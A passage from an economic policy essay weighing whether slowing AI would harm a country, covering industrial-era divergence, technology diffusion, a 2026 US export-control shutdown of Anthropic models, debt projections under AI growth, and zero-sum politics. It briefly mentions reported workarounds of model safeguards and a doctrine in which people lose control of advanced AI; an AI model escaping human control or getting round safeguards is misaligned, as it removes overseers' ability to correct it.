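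Pomeranz argues that Britain escaped this limit through coal and the Americas. British coal lay close to workshops and water transport. The mines kept flooding, so their owners had good reason to pay for early steam engines to pump out the water. The engines were inefficient, but fuel at the mines was almost free. China's main deposits were in the north-west, far from the delta, and many of the mines there were so dry that the danger was fire. The Americas supplied sugar, timber and cotton, much of it produced by enslaved people, from land that Britain did not have. Pomeranz calculated that replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken more than 23 million acres of pasture, which exceeded all the farmland in Britain.

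Other historians dispute the dates and the causes. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimate that the gap opened around 1700, before industrialisation, and Joel Mokyr gives more weight to a European culture that valued and shared useful knowledge. The analogy fits AI better if Mokyr is right. On Pomeranz's account, Europe benefited from invention because it had favourable geography and an empire, which a government can't reproduce by removing rules on AI.

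Countries that industrialised late fared very differently. The United States and Germany started after Britain and overtook it in steel before 1900. Japan began in earnest after 1868 and had reached western European incomes by the 1970s. South Korea produced about a tenth as much per person as the United States in 1960, and has since caught up with Japan. India and China stayed poor for more than a century, India through colonial rule and China through invasion and civil war. An accelerationist can fairly say that missing a technological revolution for a hundred years is a disaster, but the successful latecomers show that a country can start a few decades late and still catch up.

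Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how long technologies took to reach each country over the past two centuries, and how intensively people then used them. Late arrival explains a significant part of the income gap that opened between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, technologies reached poor countries much sooner, but the gap kept widening because people there used them less.

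AI models now arrive even sooner. Microsoft, which the council quotes, found in November 2025 that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, but that the last of them, Israel, was just 11 months behind the United States. Staying 11 months behind permanently lowers output by the same share as a single 11-month delay, which is about 0.3 percent if AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth and about 2.7 percent if it adds 3. The gap stays that size as long as the lag and AI's contribution to growth stay the same, whereas the first divergence kept widening.

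### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a new technology widely matters more to a country's rise than inventing it. The usual account is that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. Ding argues that the gains large enough to change a country's rank come instead from general purpose technologies, which take decades to spread through many industries. A country therefore benefits most from a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry, which a few brilliant laboratories cannot do for it.

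His case from 1870 to 1914 illustrates this. Germany dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, and by 1914 its firms made nearly nine tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. It also had better universities than America. A contemporary who ranked countries by their advanced research might well have expected Germany to become the leading economy.

The United States did so instead, and Ding attributes much of its success to machine tools such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal precisely. British engineers had invented many of the early ones. American arms makers used such machines to make parts so alike that workers could assemble them without filing each one by hand. Mechanics then took the method into factories that made sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Colleges founded with grants of federal land trained large numbers of mechanical engineers,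 and engineering societies standardised screw threads and other parts, so that people and machines could move easily between firms. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that by 1913 American output per person was about 45 percent higher than Germany's, and total output was more than twice as large.

America also had abundant land and minerals, mass immigration and a huge home market, and it might have overtaken Germany even without better engineering schools. Ding's theory relies on three industrial revolutions, which are too few to separate causes like these. Germany's lead was also valuable, since German chemists later made fertiliser and explosives from nitrogen in the air. The case is good evidence that leading an advanced industry doesn't guarantee the top rank, but it is weaker evidence that such a lead hardly matters.

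As in Acemoglu's calculation, the national gain from AI is the share of the economy that uses it multiplied by how much it raises output there. If the leading country's model raises output by 10 percent but is used in only 30 percent of the economy, the national gain is 3 percent. A follower whose older model raises output by 8 percent gains 4 percent if half of its economy uses the model. The follower gains more as long as its advantage in adoption is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in quality. This no longer holds if the older model can't do the most valuable work at all.

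A government could therefore limit the training of the most powerful new models while helping hospitals, schools and small firms to use existing ones. It could also lead in developing new models while neglecting their wider use. Microsoft estimated that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates were using AI at the end of 2025, compared with about 28 percent in the United States, which ranked 24th. The country with the best models can therefore be well behind in spreading them, although these figures don't measure how much users get done and so don't prove that the Emirates gained more. Slowing the development of advanced models might still hurt adoption indirectly, because engineers who leave the leading laboratories take their skills to other firms.

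Ding expected the United States to do better than China at diffusion. His 2023 paper, summarised in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, argued that China was much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, and that mainstream accounts overrated the country because they overlooked this. Chinese policy now puts more weight on adoption, a change that Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes to constraints on the industry and the government's priorities. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that China has recognised that the country with the most powerful model may not be the strongest AI power, and that it is seeking dominance through cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

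The same competition is under way in Africa. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, writes that Washington is racing for the frontier and missing the race over diffusion, while African developers choose models for practical reasons such as price and access. But a Chinese model's popularity with developers in Nairobi does not by itself make a factory in Henan more productive. Exports can bring a country influence and some revenue, whereas Ding's theory concerns productivity at home, so popularity abroad would not disprove his judgement about China.

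### When the supplier can switch off the model

Accelerationists reply that a follower can use foreign AI only as long as the leader allows it. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines sovereignty as how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and compares AI with air power. A country that buys foreign fighter jets but cannot design or build its own always depends on its supplier, and if it flies them from another nation's airfield, it can lose the use of them overnight. Clancy and Naugle's model is a causal diagram that they have not tested against data, and it assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power. It describes a risk without showing how large it is. They also warn that AI sovereignty is enormously expensive, so a smaller country might pay more for independence than it would lose from an occasional interruption in its access to foreign AI.

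In June 2026, the US government showed that such an interruption was possible. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

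The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards. It considered these workarounds minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip equipment bound for China, but never one that covered all foreigners worldwide. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the department also stretched technology-transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model.

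The episode supports the accelerationists on an important point, that friendly countries have no guarantee of access. Customers in Germany or Japan lost the models as quickly as customers in China would have, and not because of anything they had done differently. A year earlier, the same administration had announced that it would scrap its predecessor's limits on AI exports because they would stifle innovation, so customers could not have inferred much from its stated policy. Even after access returned, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described relations between the company and the administration as a fragile truce.

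But Americans lost access to the models too, so for nearly three weeks living in the leading country gave ordinary users no advantage. Having the best AI companies did not protect anyone from a decision by their government. Everyone could still use Anthropic's less powerful models or those of its competitors. Most firms had to switch from the best model to the next best one. That might matter little to an office that drafts letters but a great deal to a laboratory whose work only the newest model can do.

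It was also a mild test, because a government that wanted to hurt a rival in wartime could cut off every American model at once and keep them off for years. A country can prepare for this without building a frontier model. It can sign contracts with suppliers in several countries, build its own data centres, and keep copies of open-weight models, which a foreign government cannot remotely switch off. Those copies would become outdated during a long embargo, but the economy would not lose AI altogether. Cutting off access also harms the leader, because each withdrawal gives foreign customers a reason to choose a supplier that cannot cut them off.

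Accelerationists also say that the leader will keep the profits. If AI raises a follower's output by 4 percent, and the follower pays foreign suppliers 1 percent of its output for the service, it keeps three quarters of the gain. A supplier with no competitors could charge nearly the whole gain. What a follower keeps depends more on how many companies can offer a good enough model than on which country has the best one. A country can also profit from a different part of the business, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, stresses that countries have gained influence from narrow but critical points of leverage, and thinks that nobody can yet say with much confidence who will gain most from AI.

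The military objection is harder to answer. Clancy and Naugle point out that a small fleet of the newest fighters could do well against a larger one that is several generations older, so a country can't always make up for worse weapons by having more of them. Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their main case, that general purpose technologies change warfare broadly but slowly, and favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. On that view, wide adoption at home is also the basis of military strength. Yet some military uses don't require wide adoption. If a new model can find flaws in an enemy's networks that older ones miss, a single team can use it within days, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

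### What would make a lead permanent

Britain lost its lead in industry, and followers have usually learned from leaders at less than the original cost. The main argument that AI will be different is that AI could take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems learn to do most of the work of improving AI, so progress no longer depends on scarce human experts. The leader's systems are better at this work, so its advantage grows ever faster. The leader turns that advantage into new weapons and defences, and can then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

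The second step needs more than automation. If both sides' systems improve by the same percentage each month, a 10 percent lead remains a 10 percent lead. It grows only if better systems improve at a faster percentage rate. Suppose this rate is proportional to ability and, in suitable units, the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0. After 0.9 periods, the leader has reached 110, which is 11 times the follower's level of 10. But the follower also reaches 110 about 0.09 periods later, because it follows the same path and the delay between them stays the same.

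Self-improvement alone therefore makes a short lead more powerful without making it longer. To make the lead permanent, the leader must either stop the follower during that time or have a lasting advantage that the follower can't match or copy, such as far more computing power. Supporters of the dominance doctrine recognise this and, as Amadori and colleagues explain, expect the winner to be able to shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Some hope that a coalition of democracies would instead use its lead to negotiate limits with everyone else.

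Scholars disagree about each of these steps. Some doubt that research can speed up so much when experiments still need chips, electricity and time. Those who expect this speedup say AI would relieve these shortages too, for example by designing better chips. Scholars also dispute whether a country with a superior weapon design could build enough weapons to defeat a nuclear-armed state before rivals copied the design. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without letting one country prevail over all the others. In their view, AI is more like electricity, and Ding's evidence about adoption applies.

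Supporters of the extinction doctrine accept that progress could be this fast, but they expect people to lose control of the resulting systems, so no country would hold the lead. Past industrial revolutions can't settle that disagreement, because none of them involved a technology that could improve itself. The Council of Economic Advisers also cannot use the argument for a permanent lead, because its report does not analyze human-level AI.

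## Whether a country needs AI growth to carry its public debt

Even if a country that slows AI keeps growing, slower growth could make it poorer by bringing on a debt crisis. Elon Musk made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Patel asked what the point had been of the spending cuts Musk led at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) if, as Musk predicted, AI and robots would soon make the economy grow by more than 10 percent a year. Musk replied that he had hoped to put off national bankruptcy until the robots arrived. Without AI and robots, he said, "we are 1000% going to go bankrupt as a country", and nothing else would solve the national debt.

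Fortune put that debt at $38.5 trillion, with interest of about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget. The total includes money the government owes its own trust funds. Economists usually leave that part out, and the rest is about equal to a year's GDP.

### What bankruptcy would mean for a government

A court can divide a bankrupt company's assets among its creditors, but no court can do that to the United States. Nearly all federal debt is a promise to pay dollars, and the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, can create dollars and buy government bonds with them. Musk made much the same point later in the interview, saying that American states have to stay more or less within their budgets or go bankrupt, "but the federal government just prints more money".

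A government that owes money in a currency it doesn't control is in a weaker position than one that borrows in its own. Greece owed euros, which it could not create on its own, and in 2012 its private bondholders had to give up more than half of what it owed them. The United States borrows in dollars, so it would miss a payment only if its politicians let it, for example if Congress refused to raise the legal limit on borrowing.

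If the Federal Reserve created money to buy bonds on a huge scale while the economy was already busy, prices would rise and lenders would be repaid in dollars that bought less. Three years of inflation 5 percentage points higher than lenders had expected would reduce the real value of existing fixed-rate debt by about 14 percent. But lenders would then demand higher interest on new bonds, and the Treasury has to refinance about a third of its debt every year. Interest rates could also jump before any inflation, which might force the government to raise taxes and cut benefits quickly. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, distinguishes six kinds of fiscal crisis and, according to Fortune, considers some form of crisis "almost inevitable" unless policy changes.

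A severe debt crisis could make a country poorer for years, so Musk's worry is reasonable even if "bankrupt" is the wrong word. His certainty is harder to defend, because nobody knows how much debt is too much. Japan is the closest real example of the stagnant, indebted country Musk describes. It has had slow growth, a shrinking population and gross public debt above 200 percent of GDP for more than a decade, and it has not defaulted. But it borrowed at very low interest rates, mostly from its own residents, and the United States can't count on either advantage.

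### The debt equation

Economists compare debt with GDP because GDP is the income that a government can tax. The ratio changes from year to year as follows:

next year's debt ratio = this year's × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is the amount by which spending, excluding interest, exceeds revenue, as a share of GDP. Growth here is nominal, meaning it includes inflation, because a debt fixed in dollars does not rise with prices. While interest adds to the debt, growth enlarges the economy that supports it.

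Suppose debt is 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate is 4 percent and the primary deficit is 2.5 percent of GDP. At 4 percent nominal growth, growth offsets interest, and the debt-to-GDP ratio rises by 2.5 points a year. At 5 percent, it rises by about 1.5 points in the first year. Holding the ratio steady takes nominal growth of about 6.7 percent. With 2 percent inflation, that means real growth of about 4.6 percent, compared with the 1.8 percent CBO expects.

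AI could raise interest rates as well as growth. Firms would borrow more to build data centres and install new systems, and households expecting to be richer might save less. The table shows how much this matters in the first year, and what happens if the government closes the primary deficit instead.

| Nominal growth | Interest rate | Primary deficit | Debt ratio after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
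| 4% | 4% | 2.5% | 102.5% |
| 5% | 4% | 2.5% | 101.5% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 102.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 102.5% |
| 6.7% | 4% | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| 4% | 4% | 0% | 100.0% |

If interest rates rise as much as growth, the government still keeps some of the benefit of faster growth, because it pays the new rate only on new and refinanced debt and because faster growth also shrinks the primary deficit. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale 2026) cites CBO estimates of both effects. If productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than expected, debt would be 2.5 percent of GDP higher after ten years. If interest rates were 0.1 percentage points higher than expected, debt would be 0.8 percent of GDP higher. By these estimates, interest rates would have to rise about three times as much as productivity growth to cancel the gain over ten years.

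Under Musk's own forecast of 10 percent real growth, with 2 percent inflation and interest still at 4 percent, the debt ratio would fall by almost 5 points in the first year. But Fortune notes that in November 2025 he also predicted significant deflation, because output would grow faster than the money supply. If prices fell by 5 percent a year, 10 percent real growth would be only 4.5 percent growth in dollar terms, and the debt ratio would rise by about 2 points unless interest rates fell too. Musk's plan for the debt therefore also depends on the Federal Reserve preventing the deflation he expects.

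### Where the debt is heading

A rise of 2.5 points a year for thirty years takes the debt from 100 to 175 percent of GDP, which is also CBO's projection for 2056. CBO reaches that figure slightly differently. CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook* explains that the primary deficit stays at around 2 percent of GDP while interest payments climb from 3.2 percent in 2025 to 6.9 percent in 2056. The average interest rate on the debt is still below the growth rate, but Auerbach and Gale show it passing the growth rate in 2031 and the gap then widening. By 2056, interest would take 37 percent of federal revenue, up from 19 percent in 2026, according to the House Budget Committee (2026).

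The highest ratio in American history is 106 percent, reached just after the Second World War. CBO's projection is fairly optimistic, since it assumes that temporary tax cuts will expire on schedule. Auerbach and Gale expect 211 percent by 2056 if Congress extends those cuts and maintains government services. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs whose revenue CBO had counted. Permanently losing half of that revenue would add 16 percentage points to CBO's figure.

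CBO's projection already includes its small boost from AI, and the fiscal studies ask what would happen if AI added more.

### How far faster growth would help

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre that models tax and spending policy, published a relatively hopeful estimate in May 2026. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, the lab's economists put predictions from a survey of economists, technologists and others into a small model of the American economy. They assumed that productivity would rise by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent a year over the past decade. If workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into new ones, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and the debt stays at about 100 percent of GDP instead of reaching 118 percent.

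In the Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modelled a "once-in-a-generation" rise in productivity over ten years and found that it would cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent if AI worked like earlier technologies. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion by 2036.

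Smaller productivity gains would help much less. Third Way estimates in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* that AI could make GDP 1.9 percent larger by 2035 and lower the deficit by 0.3 percent of GDP. Riedl (2026) calculates in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* that an extra percentage point of productivity growth every year would bring in $834 billion in 2036, about a fifth of that year's deficit if current policies continue. Dario Amodei has said that there will be so much growth that the budget may balance without any action. Riedl replies that this would require productivity growth to rise permanently from 1.5 to about 5.5 percent a year.

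Balancing the budget is a stricter test than keeping the debt under control, though. When nominal growth is 5 percent, a country with debt of 100 percent of GDP can run a total deficit of about 4.8 percent of GDP every year without raising that ratio. An AI boom could therefore stop the debt from outgrowing the economy even if the budget stayed far from balanced.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, modeled four versions of an AI boom over thirty years, using the US Congressional Budget Office's projection and its earlier estimates of how the budget responds to growth. In the mildest version, AI raises annual growth in total factor productivity among private businesses from 1.1 to 1.6 percent, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is 16 percent higher than projected, and the debt reaches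 136 percent of GDP instead of 175 percent, which removes about half of the projected increase.

| Scenario | Debt with the AI boom | Debt without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yale: full employment | 100% in 2035 | 118% |
| Yale: job losses, $5,500 a year per displaced worker | 108% in 2035 | 118% |
| Yale: job losses, about $42,000 a year per displaced worker | 112% in 2035 | 118% |
| Dynan and colleagues: TFP growth up 0.5 points, gains shared | 136% in 2056 | 175% |
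| Dynan and colleagues: same growth, gains go to the richest fifth | 126% in 2056 | 175% |
| Dynan and colleagues: same growth and distribution, 2% fewer workers | 126% in 2056 | 175% |
| Dynan and colleagues: TFP growth up 1 point, gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth, 6% fewer workers | 126% in 2056 | 175% |

Higher interest rates reduce these gains but do not eliminate them. Dynan and colleagues follow CBO in assuming that rates rise by about as much as TFP growth. If rates did not rise at all, debt in the mildest scenario would be another 12 points lower. Rates might rise by more than assumed if an AI boom needed continuing investment in computers and power, or by less if foreign savers sent their money to the United States.

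Higher tax revenue, which most people imagine when they speak of growing out of a debt, accounts for little of the improvement. In the mildest scenario, debt falls by 39 points, and only 2 of those come from higher revenue as a share of GDP. Another 7 come from the existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest. The other 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than GDP. Social Security, the public pension, bases a new retiree's benefit on wages but afterwards raises it only with prices, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow fast. In the calculation, spending on defence, research and other programmes that Congress funds each year also drops from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP.

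Congress has not usually behaved that way. Outside the largest benefit programmes, it has kept spending roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". If all federal spending kept pace with the economy, only about 9 of the 39 points of improvement would remain, and debt would still reach about 166 percent of GDP. An accelerationist could rightly reply that holding pensions steady in a richer country is far easier than cutting them in a stagnant one, but politicians would still have to accept the spending restraint.

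### Displaced workers and lightly taxed profits

The Yale results get worse when AI pushes people out of the workforce. If the government spends $5,500 a year on each displaced worker, about what it spends on an unemployed person now, the AI boom lowers debt in 2035 by 10 points of GDP instead of nearly 18. If it spends about $42,000, as it does on the average retiree, the improvement shrinks to 6 points. The extra spending accounts for 4 points of the lost improvement. The other 8 or so come from the cheaper support and the job losses themselves, because people who stop working also stop producing and paying tax on their wages.

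The headline of *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) says that AI can do this only if Washington abandons displaced workers. But the scenario that stabilises the debt, as Axios describes it, has full employment, so few displaced workers would need support. A government that offered no help during mass job losses would save the cost of support but still lose the tax on those workers' wages.

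Riedl estimates the cost of displacement at 15 to 40 percent of the new tax revenue, or more than all of it if the government also paid everyone $3,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues calculate that larger payments of $15,000 a year per person would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. Even in their fastest scenario, AI makes GDP only 9 percent larger after ten years, which is about $3.4 trillion in today's prices. The government could replace some existing benefits with the payments, but the poorest recipients might then lose out.

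The budget also depends on who earns the new income. The United States taxes wages more heavily than profits and investment gains, with top federal rates of 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. In July 2026, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale team modelled an economy that grew by 3.3 percent a year while workers' share of income fell. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that federal revenue in 2030 was only $216 billion higher in their model, against an expected deficit of $2.2 trillion.

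The same problem is larger in the fastest scenario in the study by Dynan and colleagues. This scenario has twice as much extra growth as the others, but all the gains go to owners of capital, who pay an assumed 15 percent tax on their extra income. Debt reaches 126 percent of GDP, no lower than in the scenarios with half the extra growth. If the gains went to the richest fifth through both wages and investments, which are taxed at 25.9 percent on average, debt would fall to 81 percent, below today's level. That 45-point difference is larger than the benefit of the mildest AI boom. Congress could close part of the gap by taxing capital more, although higher rates might discourage investment or drive it abroad.

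Harris and colleagues combine these problems with several others. In their most disruptive case, 6 million fewer people work in 2036, and better medicine keeps 3 million more people of retirement age alive to draw pensions and health benefits. Debt service costs about $60 billion more by 2036, and an international arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade. Together with the shift from wages to profits, these effects offset over half of the $2.2 trillion gain. The interest and defence costs are small compared with that total, so most of the loss must come from longer lives, fewer workers and lower taxes on profits than on wages. The remaining gain could still hold the debt roughly steady, but only after an unusually large rise in productivity. An earlier model in *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024) included the possibility that AI would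 increase the deficit by up to 1 percent of GDP in 2044.

### Taxes and spending without faster AI

Musk's claim that nothing but AI can solve the debt is wrong. Auerbach and Gale calculate that permanent tax rises or spending cuts worth 2.33 percent of GDP (about $707 billion a year in today's economy), starting in 2027, would leave debt in 2056 at 99 percent of GDP, the same as at the end of 2025. Congress could do this by increasing all federal tax revenue by 14 percent, or by cutting all spending except interest, Social Security and Medicare by 20 percent. These changes would be large but not unheard-of. Federal, state and local taxes together take about a quarter of American GDP, compared with about a third in the average rich country. In the 1990s, tax rises and limits on spending, helped by a technology boom, turned large federal deficits into surpluses.

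The mildest AI boom in the study by Dynan and colleagues achieves about half as much as those measures. It lowers debt in 2056 by as much as permanent tax rises or spending cuts of roughly 1.2 percent of GDP would. It is also much more pleasant, since people end up richer instead of paying more. Musk is more convincing about the politics. He told Patel that he had found it extremely difficult to cut even obvious waste, and hardly anyone in Washington is offering to raise taxes or reduce pensions. But a government that waits for AI is taking a gamble, because the necessary tax rises and cuts grow with every year of delay.

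A country that slows AI for a while gives up only part of this help. In the mildest scenario, the effect on the debt grows roughly with the square of time, because faster growth improves the budget a little more each year and the savings add up. If the boom started two years late, debt in 2056 would be about 141 percent of GDP instead of 136 percent. Tax rises or spending cuts worth less than $50 billion a year in today's economy would make up the difference. Even if Musk is right about double-digit growth, two more years at today's pace would raise the debt from 100 to about 105 percent of GDP before it began to fall.

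## Whether a stagnant economy turns people against each other

Even in a country with manageable debts, people who stopped expecting to get richer could start fighting over what they already had. Andreessen asserts this in one sentence of his manifesto, while Peter Thiel has argued for it for more than a decade. Thiel said in The American Interest's *A Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2012) that politics works when it produces compromises from which most people benefit most of the time. Without growth, he said, there is "a loser for every winner", and most of the losers come to suspect a racket. In *The Challenge of the Future* (2014), he described earlier societies as static, with people succeeding by seizing things from others.

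Thiel returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. Many problems get worse, he said, in a society "where people only get ahead by taking from each other". He pointed out that budget deficits, student debt and the overproduction of PhDs all presuppose a lot of future growth. Many public pensions do too, because today's workers pay for today's retirees. If the number of retirees rises while wages stand still, either workers pay more or retirees get less. Thiel also expects growing resentment of inherited wealth. People without rich parents can catch up when an economy grows fast, because most wealth has yet to be created, but in a stagnant economy inheritance may decide who does well.

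The interviewer reminded Thiel that the economist Joseph Schumpeter had predicted the opposite, that innovation would turn the groups it displaced against capitalism. Thiel conceded that "technology is not a panacea for everything" and that some technologies are dangerous, mentioning nuclear war. He defended only the narrower claim that many problems get worse without growth. As evidence, he said American inequality rose only a little between 1945 and 1968 and much more during the stagnation since. But France has grown more slowly than the United States since 1980, and its income inequality has risen much less, so slow growth can't be the whole explanation.

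An economy is strictly zero-sum only when it doesn't grow at all. Suppose a group that earns a fifth of national income wants a raise. If national income grows by 2 percent, the group can get up to 10 percent more without anyone else losing income. At 1 percent growth, the most it can get is 5 percent, and at zero, any raise comes out of someone else's income. Slower growth therefore leaves less to bargain over. But the 1.7 percent a year that CBO's forecast implies without AI would still give Americans more than $500 billion of new income to share every year.

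### Why growth might make people more generous

The economist Benjamin Friedman thinks trouble can start well before growth reaches zero. In *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), a lecture summarising his 2005 book of the same name, he argues that when most people's living standards are rising, a society tends to offer more opportunity, tolerate minorities better, treat the poor more generously and strengthen its democracy. When living standards stagnate, it often goes backwards in these respects, however rich it already is.

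Friedman's explanation starts with how people judge their own income. They compare it with what they used to have and with what the people around them have. Only the first comparison can favour everyone at once, because not everyone can be richer than their neighbours. Friedman supposes that people who are doing well on one comparison care less about the other, so those who are getting ahead mind less when others do too. He cites plenty of evidence that people make both comparisons, but acknowledges that the trade-off between them is an assumption.

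Much of Friedman's evidence comes from American attitudes to immigrants. Anti-immigrant violence broke out in the 1850s, and hostile agitation returned in the 1880s and 1890s. The country became more welcoming after 1900, passed very restrictive laws in the 1920s and reformed them after the Second World War. He thinks it would be foolish to attribute every change to prosperity or stagnation, but more foolish to deny that they played a part. The 1920s fit his theory less well because the decade was prosperous overall. However, farmers were in a slump, and Congress passed the strictest law during a short recession in 1924.

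The Great Depression is a harder case. In *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, a blog review of the book, Lorenzo (2009) points out that Friedman regards the New Deal as progress and admits that it came out of the worst slump in American history. Germany had a comparable slump, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Economic collapse can clearly help destroy a democracy, but the American case shows that it doesn't always do so.

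Friedman also predicted that China would become significantly more liberal and democratic within his lifetime if it kept growing, much as South Korea had become a democracy about a quarter of a century after its fast growth began in the early 1960s. Chinese output per person has more than tripled since he made the prediction, but political control has tightened, and in 2018 the country abolished the term limit on its presidency. He may still turn out to be right, but twenty years of very fast growth have not yet brought the change he expected.

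A review on Equitable Growth's website likens society in Friedman's account to a bicycle, which is stable only while growth keeps the wheels turning. The comparison makes the danger sound more sudden than Friedman does. He imagines people comparing their lives with their parents', and says that even five years of falling incomes is not a long time for his theory. On his account, a temporary delay in AI would matter much less than a generation without progress.

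### Growth in childhood and zero-sum beliefs

The best evidence from a rich country is a survey of about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, asked people how far they agreed with four statements. One was that when one income group gets richer, it is usually at the expense of others. The others made the same claim about ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, and countries that trade. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the rest, so the economists combined the answers into an index from 0 (least zero-sum) to 1. The average score was 0.51.

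Respondents also rated how well off their household was compared with other families, on a five-step scale, and how well off their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents had been. People who had moved up one step from their parents scored about 0.02 lower on the index of zero-sum thinking, or 0.04 lower after allowing for their current position. Upward moves by earlier generations were associated with similar differences. But people whose families had moved down were not significantly more zero-sum than those whose families had not moved. This suggests that moving up makes people less suspicious of others' gains, but gives little support to the idea that moving down makes them more suspicious.

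These results don't directly test the accelerationist claim, because the scale measures rank, and nobody would move up a step if everyone's income doubled. Chinoy and colleagues address national growth by comparing generations. Americans born in the 1940s and 1950s grew up while the incomes of the poorer half of the population were rising fast, and they think in much less zero-sum terms than people born since 1980, who experienced far less growth in their youth. However, the young may think differently simply because they are young.

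To separate the effect of age from that of experience, the economists used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries one question about zero-sum beliefs. Because countries boomed and stagnated at different times, people of the same age had grown up with different amounts of growth. Each extra percentage point of annual growth in GDP per person during someone's first 20 years was associated with a zero-sum score about 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The relationship is statistically solid but small. Someone who grew up with 3 percent growth would score about 0.007 lower than someone who grew up with 1 percent.

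Suppose AI would add 3 percentage points to annual growth but arrives two years late. For a child born at the start of the delay, average growth over 20 years would be 0.3 points lower, and the child would end up about 0.001 more zero-sum. This calculation may understate the effect of stagnation because it compares people of different ages in the same country and survey. If a slump made people of all ages more hostile at once, the comparison would not show it, and that general rise in hostility is closer to what Thiel has in mind.

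Zero-sum beliefs also lead to fairly ordinary politics. Americans who hold them are more likely to support redistribution, universal health care and affirmative action, and to want less immigration. In 2016, the Democrats with the strongest zero-sum beliefs were unusually likely to vote for Donald Trump. Many democracies use redistribution to settle disputes over income, though someone who fears that stagnation will drive people towards socialism, as the Salient's interviewer says Thiel does, may count support for it as part of the damage. Chinoy and colleagues did not study whether zero-sum beliefs make anyone violent.

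### Income shocks and civil war

Economists studying whether falling incomes cause violence have mostly looked at civil wars in poor countries. A correlation between weak growth and war isn't enough to show that one led to the other, because war also damages economies, and investors may leave when they expect a war.

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999 to separate the effect of growth on conflict from the effect of conflict on growth. Farmers there irrigated very little land, so a dry year reduced national income, while war had no effect on rainfall. The economists estimated how much of each year's growth was due to changes in rainfall, then checked whether that part predicted conflict. They counted as conflict any fighting between a government and an armed group that killed at least 25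 people in a year, which occurred in 27 percent of the country-years they studied. A drop of 5 percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. They argue that young men with no work are cheap to recruit and that weak governments can't stop the militias that recruit them.

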